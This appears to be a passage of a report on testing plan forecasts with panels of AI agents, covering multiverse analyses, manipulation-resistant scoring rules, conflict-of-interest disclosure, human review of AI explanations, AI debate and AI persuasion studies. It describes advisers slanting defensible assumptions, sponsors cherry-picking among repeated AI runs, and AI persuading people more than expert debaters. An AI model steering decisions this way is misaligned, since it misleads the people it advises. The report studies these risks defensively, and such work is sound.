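Gao and Xiao tested ten papers from a leading management journal, using 1,755 combinations of choices. The direction of the published effect usually held, but the share of combinations in which it was also statistically significant ranged from zero in two papers to 78% for one result in another. The papers mostly did not discuss the choices that mattered most, and in five of them the data contradicted an explicit claim about robustness. Where a paper did explain an important choice, the tests often supported it. The procedure typically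 cost $56 and took about three hours of agents' time per paper.

Even a high share of agreement can mislead. In one paper, 91 of 192 combinations supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the action that was supposed to cause it. The researchers picked some of the ten papers deliberately, so the results do not show how often published findings are fragile. They also do not know how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

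The list of choices depends on the model that writes it. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, it did not propose adjusting for a trend that began before the change under study, and it found support for the published result in 46% of combinations, compared with 10% when the adjustment was included. Whenever Gao and Xiao saw a model omit an important choice, the result looked more robust than it should have. They recommend combining lists from several models.

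### Choices that a checklist misses

A council could instead give its forecasters a standard checklist of choices to report. The answers would be easy to compare, but the checklist would miss any choice its author did not expect. Bertran and colleagues used 21 categories to classify their agents' decisions, and a third of the decisions on the football data fitted none of them.

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, built the list from the analyses. They took 204 of the AI analyses of the football data and 19 human ones, and used AI models to extract each decision from the code. They then treated two decisions as rival answers to the same question if a competent analyst could not make both in the same analysis, and as answers to different questions otherwise. In the insulation plan, 36 crews and 40 crews are rivals, but an adviser can assume both 36 crews and a late contract,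 so these belong to separate choices.

The method found 317 choices, of which 17 were both common and disputed. Of the choices that analysts faced most often, 60% had no counterpart in the fixed list used for the original study. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, though this figure roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. Repeating the grouping on the same input gave between about 281 and 317 choices, so the total is uncertain. The common choices were stable, and all 40 that came up in more than ten analyses reappeared in a second complete run.

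Balaji and colleagues tested the method on one dataset and have not yet studied how people use the results. Charting the 223 analyses cost $804, but a council would need to spend less on a dozen short forecasts. A person could use the same test to compare a dozen registers by hand in an afternoon.

### Questions without a dataset

These studies all analyse existing data, and none asked AI agents to forecast a plan. An analyst who disputes a choice can change it and recompute the estimate from the same records. A forecaster who changes the contract stage from three months to eight can also recompute the total, but both figures are guesses about what the city will do, and there are no records of this programme to test them against.

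*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on questions without data. It presents a system that answers an open-ended question with a tree of decisions instead of a single reply. For "Should we fear death?", a user might first decide whether to think about what death takes away or about how it feels to face it. Each option leads to further decisions and eventually to different answers, and the user can go back and choose differently. AI agents check the tree for faults, such as missing reasonable options or options that carry unstated commitments, and another agent repairs them. The researchers adjusted the checks with one expert in each of three fields.

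Fifteen students tried it, five in each field. The philosophy students each wrote a short essay after talking to ChatGPT, then revised it after exploring the tree. One reversed their answer, and the others added questions or requirements, changed a conclusion or restructured the argument. A second group wrote rules for how an AI assistant should answer a difficult request. One student in that group noticed that a single doubtful assumption early in the tree had produced a set of bad answers. A council would hope to spot the same kind of assumption in a set of forecasts.

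Not everyone found the tree helpful. One philosophy student called it overwhelming, and another worried about losing sight of the original question. In the group writing rules, three people became more confident in their answers and two became less confident. Lower confidence may be the right response to learning how much an answer assumes, but the study did not measure whether anyone's judgement improved. Every participant used the ordinary method first, so some would probably have revised their work even without the tree, because they had more time to think.

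### A panel for the insulation plan

The council can adapt these methods as follows. The order is a judgement based on studies of other tasks.

1. Give the same plan, papers and neutral brief to forecasters that use several different models, each in a separate conversation. Ask each for a formula, a register and then a forecast.
2. List every choice on which the registers or formulas differ, including anything that appears in only one of them.
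3. Have someone who has not seen the totals remove the options that the plan or the evidence rules out.
4. Run every remaining combination through the formula, and calculate how much of the spread each choice explains.
5. Ask the council to settle the choices it controls, then run the panel again.

Suppose six forecasters all use the records of the ten past programmes and assume five months for contracts, 35% take-up, 12 homes per crew per month and a 95% pass rate. They disagree about the number of crews and about whether the 24 months start with the council's vote or with the first signed contract. The table gives their forecasts, which are invented for this example.

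| Crews | 24 months from the vote (19 working months) | 24 months from the first contract (24 working months) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 7,798 | 9,850 |
| 38 | 8,231 | 10,397 |
| 40 | 8,664 | 10,500 |

Five of the six forecasts meet the target of 8,000 homes, but that majority is little reassurance because the start date explains about 91% of the variance. The council can settle that date by clarifying its own wording. If it meant 24 months from its vote, the forecasts in the right-hand column no longer apply, and the range shrinks from about 2,700 homes to fewer than 900. The remaining disagreement is about crews, and the council can reduce it by contract. With 19 working months, the city needs 37 crews to meet the target.

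Running the panel again shows what the register still leaves out. Bertran and colleagues did something similar with one of the 29 teams in the football study. They gave AI agents that team's documented method and let them depart from it where they saw good reason to. The new estimates clustered around the original, so the details the team had left out made little difference. If the council's second panel still disagrees widely, the register needs more rows.

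The council can also see where its first adviser's forecast of 9,576 homes falls among the others. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, the probability that another defensible analysis would give a result at least as extreme. If only four of 100 forecasts reached 9,576 homes, the m-value of the adviser's forecast would be 0.04. The council would then have reason to ask the adviser for evidence, but the m-value would not show that the forecast was wrong or that the adviser had picked it to persuade.

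An m-value also depends on which options the panel of AI agents considers. When Miao and colleagues applied the measure to the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% of them fell in the most extreme 5% of the range that AI agents produced. Some of those analysts may have selected unusual results. But if AI agents consider fewer options than people, as they did in Gao and Xiao's study, some reasonable human analyses will also look extreme.

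### When every forecaster makes the same choice

A panel can reveal a choice only if at least two of its members make it differently. All six insulation forecasters, for example, left out slow sign-up. If crews are half idle for the first six months, the three forecasts that count from the vote fall to between 6,566 and 7,296, and all miss the target. The council could not have seen this risk from the spread of the forecasts. Shared optimism, such as models' tendency to underestimate their own remaining budgets, would also move every forecast without widening the spread.

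Adding more copies of one model does little about this. The 34 agents, for example, all counted shares. Models from different companies help somewhat, but they learn from much of the same text. An AI checker that looks for missing options may have the same gaps as the forecasters it checks.

People with experience of similar programmes are more likely to notice what the models leave out. An installer who has waited a month for households to return forms will probably ask about slow sign-up. The council should ask the installer for a list of choices before sharing the panel's list, because people may copy a polished example as readily as Gao and Xiao's agents did.

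## Guarding against choices made to sway the decision

A panel of forecasters and a talk with an installer can reveal choices that an adviser overlooked. They help less against an adviser who knows about every choice and picks values to produce a particular verdict. An adviser can steer a decision this way without entering anything false.

### How far defensible entries can move the forecast

In the invented insulation register, the adviser can defend any value within an entry's range. Choosing the least favourable value for every entry gives a forecast of 5,462 homes, and choosing the most favourable gives 11,652. An adviser who wants a particular total between the two can reach it using only values they can defend.

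A reviewer would probably notice five extreme values in a row, but small shifts are harder to object to. The table starts from the middle of each capacity range and moves every entry slightly down or up, with take-up fixed at 35%.

| Choice of values | Crews | Working months | Homes per crew per month | Pass rate | Homes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly below the middle | 37 | 19.5 | 11.5 | 90% | 7,468 |
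| Middle | 38 | 20 | 11.75 | 91% | 8,126 |
| Slightly above the middle | 39 | 20.5 | 12 | 92% | 8,826 |

Changing the assumptions by one crew, two weeks, a quarter of a home and one percentage point is enough to turn a forecast of narrow success into one of clear failure, yet nobody could fairly call any of the values dishonest.

### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

As a remedy, the council could reward advisers for accuracy, but it can score only the forecast for the plan it adopts, because it never sees how the other plan would have turned out.

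Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.1, and the council adopts whichever has the higher forecast. (These probabilities are illustrative and unrelated to the stress test of plans A and B.) An honest adviser gets A adopted and has an expected squared error of 0.25. An adviser who forecasts 0.05 for A and an honest 0.1 for B gets B adopted and has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The second adviser gets a much better score by getting the council to adopt the plan that is much less likely to succeed.

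An honest forecast of *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest for an even chance and close to zero for a plan that will almost certainly fail. Rewarding accuracy therefore gives advisers a reason to favour predictable plans, good or bad. The adviser in this example is interested only in the score, not in housing, and will build up an excellent record for accuracy. Plan B will fail nine times in ten, as forecast, and nobody will learn that plan A was better.

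Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) reports their finding that no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives when the client always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule, such as squared error, treats success and failure alike, so a forecast of 90% followed by success scores the same as a forecast of 10% followed by failure.

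Forecasters with an incentive to manipulate a decision don't always do so. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated software agents that learned by trial and error how to report to such a client. Some learned to manipulate the decision much as Othman and Sandholm had predicted, but in most simulations the agents learned to report much as they did under a rule that rewards honesty. The strategy they learned depended on where they started.

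### Better rewards and their costs

One solution is for the council to choose partly at random. It might adopt the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, then divide the squared error for the adopted plan by the chance that plan had of being chosen. An error on the less likely plan is scored less often but counts for more, so the two effects cancel. The honest adviser's expected penalty is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Forecasting 0.05 for A raises it to 0.4525 + 0.09 = 0.5425, so honesty now gives the lower penalty. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

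The drawback is that the council sometimes adopts the worse plan, which in this example cuts its overall chance of success from 50% to 46%. It could lower B's chance of adoption to 1%, but any error in the forecast for B would then count a hundred times over. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that such small probabilities make rewards erratic and expose the client to large worst-case losses. The council would also struggle to explain to tenants why it had drawn lots and picked the programme it expected to fail.

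Another approach is to reward the adviser for the plan's success as well as for accuracy. For example, an adviser who forecasts a chance *p* could gain 2*p* − *p*² points if the adopted plan succeeds and lose *p*² points if it fails. An adviser who honestly forecasts a plan with a true chance *q* can expect *q*² points, which is 0.25 if the council adopts A and 0.01 if it adopts B. Any other forecast for A lowers the expected score. However, the rule gives the adviser no reason to be honest about the rejected plan, since forecasting 1% or 40% for B doesn't change the score.

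It also gives the adviser a reason to want some plan adopted. If the council rejects any plan rated below 60%, an adviser who gives plan A a 50% chance expects 0.24 points from claiming 60% and nothing from reporting 50%. Paying the adviser 0.36 points whenever the council rejects both plans would remove this incentive, but the council would be paying for forecasts it could never check against a result.

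Many advisers care about the decision for other reasons. A consultant, for example, may hope to manage the programme. Boutilier designed scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the choice in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). *Beyond Self-Resolution* calls these compensation rules, because the reward has to offset what the expert would gain by swaying the decision. To set that reward, the council needs a good idea of what the stake is worth to the consultant, who may prefer not to reveal it.

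Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores each adviser relative to a rival, so one adviser's gain is the other's loss. An adviser gains nothing by getting an easily predicted plan adopted, because that helps the rival equally. If one adviser dishonestly forecasts 0.05 for A, the other forecasts 0.5, and the council averages the two, the result is 0.275 and the council still adopts A. The dishonest adviser then has an expected error of 0.4525, against the rival's 0.25. An adviser who overstated B enough to get it adopted would also lose to a rival who was honest about B.

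With three or more forecasters, two could collude against another, and the guarantee for this averaging rule holds only if no group can gain by colluding. Rivalry also does not correct shared mistakes, because if both advisers overlook slow sign-up, neither loses points to the other.

The council could instead score the adviser on a proxy, something it will observe whatever it decides. The adviser might forecast take-up in a one-district pilot that runs before the vote. The council can then simply adopt the plan with the better forecast, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* explains, because its decision doesn't affect the score. But a good forecast of the pilot may be a poor guide to the whole city, and the adviser can still slant any part of the forecast that the pilot doesn't test.

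### What silence should suggest

Advisers can also sway a decision by withholding information. The economist Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that sceptical readers can force an adviser to disclose everything. Suppose an adviser who wants a programme to go ahead has surveyed take-up, and can show or withhold the result but can't falsify it. The result is equally likely to be 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% or 45%.

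If the council drew no conclusion from silence, it would assume the average result, 35%. An adviser with a result of 40% or 45% would therefore show it. Once the council realises this, it will take silence to mean 25%, 30% or 35%, an average of 30%, so an adviser with 35% does better by showing it. The council will then take silence to mean 25% or 30%, so an adviser with 30% will show that result too. Only an adviser with 25% gains nothing by showing the result, so the council can infer 25% from silence.

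The argument holds only if the council knows that the survey exists and which way the adviser wants the vote to go. The council must be able to verify the result, and showing it must be no burden to the adviser. The council must also be sceptical enough to assume the worst, and the adviser must expect this.

Advisers can often withhold results because the council doesn't know what evidence they have. If there is a 50% chance that the adviser never ran a survey, even a perfectly sceptical council would assume a take-up of about 32.9% when it hears nothing, because there may be no result to report. Advisers with results of 25% or 30% would therefore keep quiet. Similarly, a council that sees ten past programmes in a reference class can't tell whether the adviser looked at fifteen.

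People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed their beliefs about how receivers would act, which were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld unless they got repeated feedback, and a council that waits two years to learn how one programme turned out gets very little.

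### Explanations that fit too well

An adviser who discloses every fact can still sway the council's decision by telling it how to interpret the facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an investor who wants to know the chance that an entrepreneur's sixth company will succeed, after the first two failed and the next three succeeded. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand and the rate has not changed, the chance of success after *s* successes in *n* attempts is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 4/7 (57%) in this case.

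The entrepreneur suggests that the two failures no longer count because something changed after them. Counting only the last three companies gives a chance of 4/5, or 80%. The investor might compare the two explanations by how well they fit the record. The probability of this sequence is 1.7% if the rate never changed and 8.3% if it changed after the second company. The entrepreneur's explanation makes the record five times as probable, even though in this example it is false.

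The explanation fits so well partly because the entrepreneur chose it after seeing the record. The entrepreneur could have put the break in any of four places, and the average fit over all four is about 3.8%. An investor who allowed for that choice would cut the explanation's advantage from a factor of five to about 2.3. The investor should also ask how often success rates really change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people do neither, and that they depend on experts to supply explanations.

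In the insulation programme, the adviser might report that the purchasing office signed its first two contracts late and its last three on time, and add that the office has a new head. All of that could be true even if the new head made no difference.

A longer record may not protect the council, because it gives a persuader more points at which to claim that conditions changed. There is some limit on the persuader, though, because an explanation that fits the past very well makes the past unsurprising and so usually gives people less reason to change their minds. Competition between persuaders strengthens this effect, since each looks for an explanation that fits better than the other's, and people may learn too little from the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also found that a persuader does better with private messages tailored to each person than with one message to everyone. An adviser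 should therefore give all council members the same explanation, in public.

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested much of this theory in online experiments. Investors saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company. They knew its chief executive had changed once and had to estimate the chance of success under the current one. Advisers sent them a story consisting only of the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. The experimenters paid a third of the advisers for high estimates from investors, a third for low ones and a third for accurate ones.

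Investors' estimates moved in the direction that suited their advisers, even when the advisers had no extra information and the investors knew that. Advisers who wanted a high estimate also tended to understate the success rate under the previous chief executive, which made their story fit the record better. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the true one, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Some of those stories came from advisers paid for accuracy, so investors weren't always choosing a slanted one.

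### Telling readers about the adviser's interests

Revealing what the adviser stands to gain is perhaps the most familiar safeguard. Barron and Fries tested it along with two others, asking investors to form their own view first and giving them private data. None of the three brought the average investor closer to the truth. The advisers in these trials knew the true success rates, so investors who distrusted them could also lose good information. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025) is a registered plan for a follow-up that tests disclosure and explicit warnings on 720 people, with advisers who know no more than the investors. The registration lists no results.

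AI advice may be harder to resist than human advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one strictly better than the other. An AI chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the experimenters presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest. Advice from people with a financial incentive also swayed choices, but significantly less.

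Disclosure helped more in a regulator's experiment on social media posts that promote investments. According to Investment Executive's *Regulatory intervention can reduce finfluencer influence*, 38.1% of people who saw the posts bought a promoted asset, compared with 8.3% of people who saw none. Disclosing the conflict of interest lowered the figure to 28.5%, removing about a third of the posts' effect. A message that debunked misleading claims in advance lowered it to 21.3%, removing more than half.

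A discount for bias can also be the wrong size. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, estimate that people value research with a conflict of interest 39% less on average. Applying the same discount to every conflicted adviser would penalise the careful ones and still let the worst mislead. People may also follow advice they distrust. *The burden of disclosure* reports six experiments on how disclosure can make people trust advice less yet comply with it more.

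On this evidence, a council should ask about its adviser's interests and stay cautious after learning them. A warning about the specific ways a forecast can mislead seems more useful than a general statement that the adviser has a stake.

### Steering a stress test

People can also sway a stress test through their choice of ranges, variants and measure of success. Slightly narrower ranges can hide a failure, and in the insulation stress test, whether plan A or plan B came out ahead depended on the measure.

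The choice of variants can matter just as much. Plan A failed in 69% of cases when each entry was set to either the adviser's own value or the low end of its range. Adding the high end of every range gives 3⁵ = 243 cases. Plan A fails in 90 of them, or 37%, although neither the plan nor the ranges have changed.

Both designs are defensible, because concentrating on unfavourable values helps to find weaknesses and including favourable ones shows the whole range. But a sponsor could quote 37% and an opponent 69%, each supported by a full set of results. The council should ask which values the test included before it considers the percentage.

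### Matching defences to weaknesses

The table pairs each opportunity for steering with a defence and the main weakness that remains.

| What someone could slant | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Values and ranges | Agree on a rule for setting them before anyone calculates a total | The rule may favour one side |
| Details that the plan leaves open | Have someone with no stake in the vote settle them without seeing the total | Whoever appoints that person has influence |
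| Evidence behind an entry | Check a random sample of entries against the original documents | Genuine documents may all come from one side |
| Variants and measure of success | Have the council fix both before the first run | The council may choose a poor measure |
| Choice of which run to show | Have someone other than the adviser log every prompt and run | Every run may use the same slanted evidence |
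| Interpretation of the evidence | Ask a rival adviser to interpret the same evidence | Both may fit the past too closely |

Barron and Fries tested the last of these defences. They varied how well a rival story fitted the company's record without changing the story's claim about the current success rate. When the rival story fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser's story. Advisers with something to gain also slanted their claims about five points less when facing the best-fitting rival than the worst-fitting one, though that estimate is imprecise. Merely contradicting the adviser may therefore achieve little, so the council should ask for a full alternative explanation of the same facts.

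In Miao and colleagues' study, AI analysts with opposing beliefs diverged mainly after they had seen results, which supports fixing ranges early. For the insulation plan, fixing the numbers early is not enough, because anyone can work out roughly what 40 crews and 21 months will produce. The council could set the ranges by a rule, which is harder to tailor to a desired total. For instance, it could decide that every range will run from the second-lowest to the second-highest result among past programmes, and have someone else select the programmes.

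Having a different party fill in the gaps works on the same principle. The adviser writes the formula, and a housing officer from another city fills in the crews and months without knowing the total or what the council hopes to hear. Gao and Xiao built a similar separation into their procedure for listing and judging choices, but they did not run the procedure without it, so how much the separation contributed is unclear. Bertran and colleagues tested bias checking more directly, and their AI auditor reduced the effect of slanted prompts without removing it.

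Spot checks work best on long registers, where nobody has time to examine every row. If an adviser has slanted 4 of 20 entries and the council picks 5 at random, the chance that it picks at least one slanted entry is:

1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16) = 72%

With only one slanted entry, the chance of picking it is 25%. The adviser should know that checks will happen but not which rows the council will pick. A slanted value inside its range doesn't look wrong, so the checker should ask what other evidence the adviser had, such as letters from contractors who offered fewer crews. It also helps to count how many entries across the register lean the same way.

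The log of runs is especially important with an AI adviser because repeating a forecast takes almost no effort. If one run in ten predicts more than 9,500 homes, a sponsor who runs the forecast 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one such prediction. The council can't tell from reading a forecast whether it is typical or the highest of 20. The log also has to include the prompts, since a small change in wording can shift the results.

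A complete log also supplies the condition that Milgrom's argument was missing, because the council then knows how many runs exist. If it has received only one of 20, it can reasonably assume that the other 19 were less favourable, so a sponsor with better results has a strong reason to show them.

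## How well human reviewers catch bad assumptions

Every defence described so far depends on someone reading the register and noticing a mistake. In several experiments, people who could see a forecast's assumptions caught no more mistakes than people who saw only the total.

### Seeing the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people used a statistical model to estimate apartment prices in New York. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second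 experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

People who saw a simple version of the formula, with two inputs, were the best at predicting its output for a new apartment. But understanding the formula better didn't help them notice an apartment that it didn't fit.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the gap to information overload, meaning that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, people who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't when a warning pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The gap was also absent in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they knew that a model existed. Another possible cause is that people in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own, and those who knew the formula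 guessed high. The fourth experiment dropped that step, but the gap remained among people who saw no warning, so the guess can't be the whole explanation.

The insulation council also has a visible formula, and the worst mistakes may come from something the formula leaves out, such as slow sign-up. But a councillor has more at stake than someone earning $2.50 for an online task, and may know the subject better. The warning is also hard to copy, because somebody has to know which entry is odd before the reviewer reads it. Correcting the model doesn't always help, either. On the ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average if they had accepted its predictions instead of adjusting them.

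### Explanations and sources

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to reviewing a register. In it, 162 people checked tables that an AI had filled in from three articles about threatened animals. Each table had five entries, such as the location of a study and its main finding, and about 30% of the answers were plausible but wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search tool ranked as most relevant, and the third read an AI's explanation of each answer. An AI adviser will usually explain its register entries too.

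| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Readers of the explanations missed more than half of the errors. They also accepted almost every correct answer, so their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, and a council that measured only overall accuracy would not have seen the problem. These readers were as confident as everyone else.

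Irons and colleagues told the AI to justify each answer, much as an adviser fills in the "basis" column of a register. For some of the wrong answers, it instead explained why they were wrong, so an AI that defended every answer might have misled people more. The main difference from a plan forecast is that the articles contained the right answers, whereas the council has no document that shows how many crews will turn up.

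One argument about such results is that explanations help only if they make the answer easier to check. A paragraph from the article lets a reader confirm "Scotland" in seconds, while a fluent justification adds more claims to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment that fits this argument. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on the incorrect ones when the response linked to sources or the explanation was inconsistent. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people also rely less on bad advice when they have more to gain from checking it.

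Sources help only if people open them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few do. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of displaying an AI's uncertainty made people less likely to click on links to sources. One participant said they didn't need to check because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

Showing people the case against an answer as well as the case for it may help them judge it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each version of the experiment had 25 people. Those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for those who also saw an argument for it and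 60.4% for those who also saw arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 40.9%, among those who saw both sides. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations and the AI's own reasoning increase false trust. One-sided explanations did make people accept more answers, 66% compared with 57%. With only about 100 wrong answers per group, most of these differences could be chance.

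It is also easier to make people rely less on AI advice than to make them better at judging when to rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person test of three remedies: a standing disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but people generally got no better at telling when to rely on the AI. Some became more confident after relying on it badly.

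### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can backfire. Disclosure might make a reviewer more sceptical of the adviser's explanation, but people generally discounted biased advice too little even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt they had given fair warning and exaggerated further to offset the discount they expected.

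Suppose an insulation adviser privately expects 30% take-up but claims 35% because they want the programme to go ahead. If they have to disclose a stake in the programme, they may raise the claim to 42% because they expect the council to be sceptical. A council that takes off four points will then assume 38%, which is further from the adviser's private estimate than the 35% it would have believed without the disclosure. Cain and colleagues report further experiments on both of the advisers' motives in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

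Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory results conflict on how general the effect is, with some suggesting that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They are sceptical of the favourable results because they think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

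Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who had reputations to protect and told clients what jars of coins were worth. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make biased advice worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Valuing the jars is a little like judging take-up, since both involve one unknown number and an adviser who gains from a high guess. But anyone can count the coins, while a council rarely learns soon enough whether its adviser exaggerated, so reputation is a weaker check on the adviser.

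### Critics and debates

Another option is to have a second AI argue against the first before a human judge decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and the person could question it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

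These results compare the same people before and after. The two groups ended about nine points apart, which could be chance with roughly 100 people in each. But an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19 points the same way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

The single adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiment is a weak comparison because the researchers told it which answer to defend, and half of those answers were wrong. An ordinary adviser defends the answer it rates as most likely. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied that more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*, using older OpenAI models. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and told them that the AI was right most of the time. It was right on three questions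 in four.

Half of the people first read AI arguments for both possible answers. They did better on the questions that the AI got wrong, but not significantly better overall, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. Across both groups, people who consulted the AI were right 71% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its answer.

Carro and colleagues also review when debate has failed to help. Short debates about a text did not improve judges' accuracy when the judges couldn't see the full text. But debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering alone. One recent study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

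This last condition is a problem for plan forecasts. Two AI advisers arguing about how fast the city signs contracts may know less than a councillor who has dealt with the purchasing office for ten years. They could still help with a technical entry, such as how often loft insulation fails inspection. The council also cannot count on critics to keep up as advisers improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work in which larger models were better critics but produced answers that were harder to criticise. In another study it cites, every oversight method succeeded less often as the system under review grew stronger.

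Using an AI as the judge is not a dependable solution either. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When copies of one model discussed a debate as a panel, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it.

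### An adviser that argues better than people do

A council may find an adviser very hard to resist when there is no opponent to argue back, as there is in a debate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. In a separate test, an AI raised more than three times as much for charity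 as professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and speed, but it gives a council some reason to limit how much an adviser may write in support of a forecast.

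Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a council that votes within a week could vote before the effect fades. However, the participants were rating their own opinions, not checking a forecast, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. A council's adviser may have no such instruction. The experiment shows how much an AI can influence people if somebody wants to use it that way, so a reviewer's feeling of being convinced by an AI is not evidence that its entries are sound.

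### Four kinds of fault

A reviewer of the insulation register has four different tasks, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The best-studied task is spotting an implausible value, such as 60 crews in a city with three small contractors. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the form of support made no significant difference to accuracy on short, single answers such as a location. On lists and summaries, people who read explanations were less accurate than people who had the full article. Reviewers may check the numbers in a register well but the paragraphs that justify them badly. However, a value can look implausible only to people who know the trade, whereas the readers in this experiment could compare each answer with an article.

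Noticing a missing entry is probably harder. Irons and colleagues used only questions that every article answered, and none of the experiments described above removed a row from a table to see whether readers would notice. The closest test is the apartment study, whose formula had no term for a mismatch between bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the formula's terms were worse at correcting for the omission. Irons and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who read excerpts worked faster than people who read the full text, but missed key information more often. A tidy register could have the same effect by keeping the reviewer's attention on the rows it contains.

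The third task is seeing that several mild values all lean one way. The people in these experiments judged each answer on its own, so their results say little about this. A reviewer can use arithmetic instead. For each entry, the position of the adviser's value in its range is:

Position = (value − low end) / (high end − low end)

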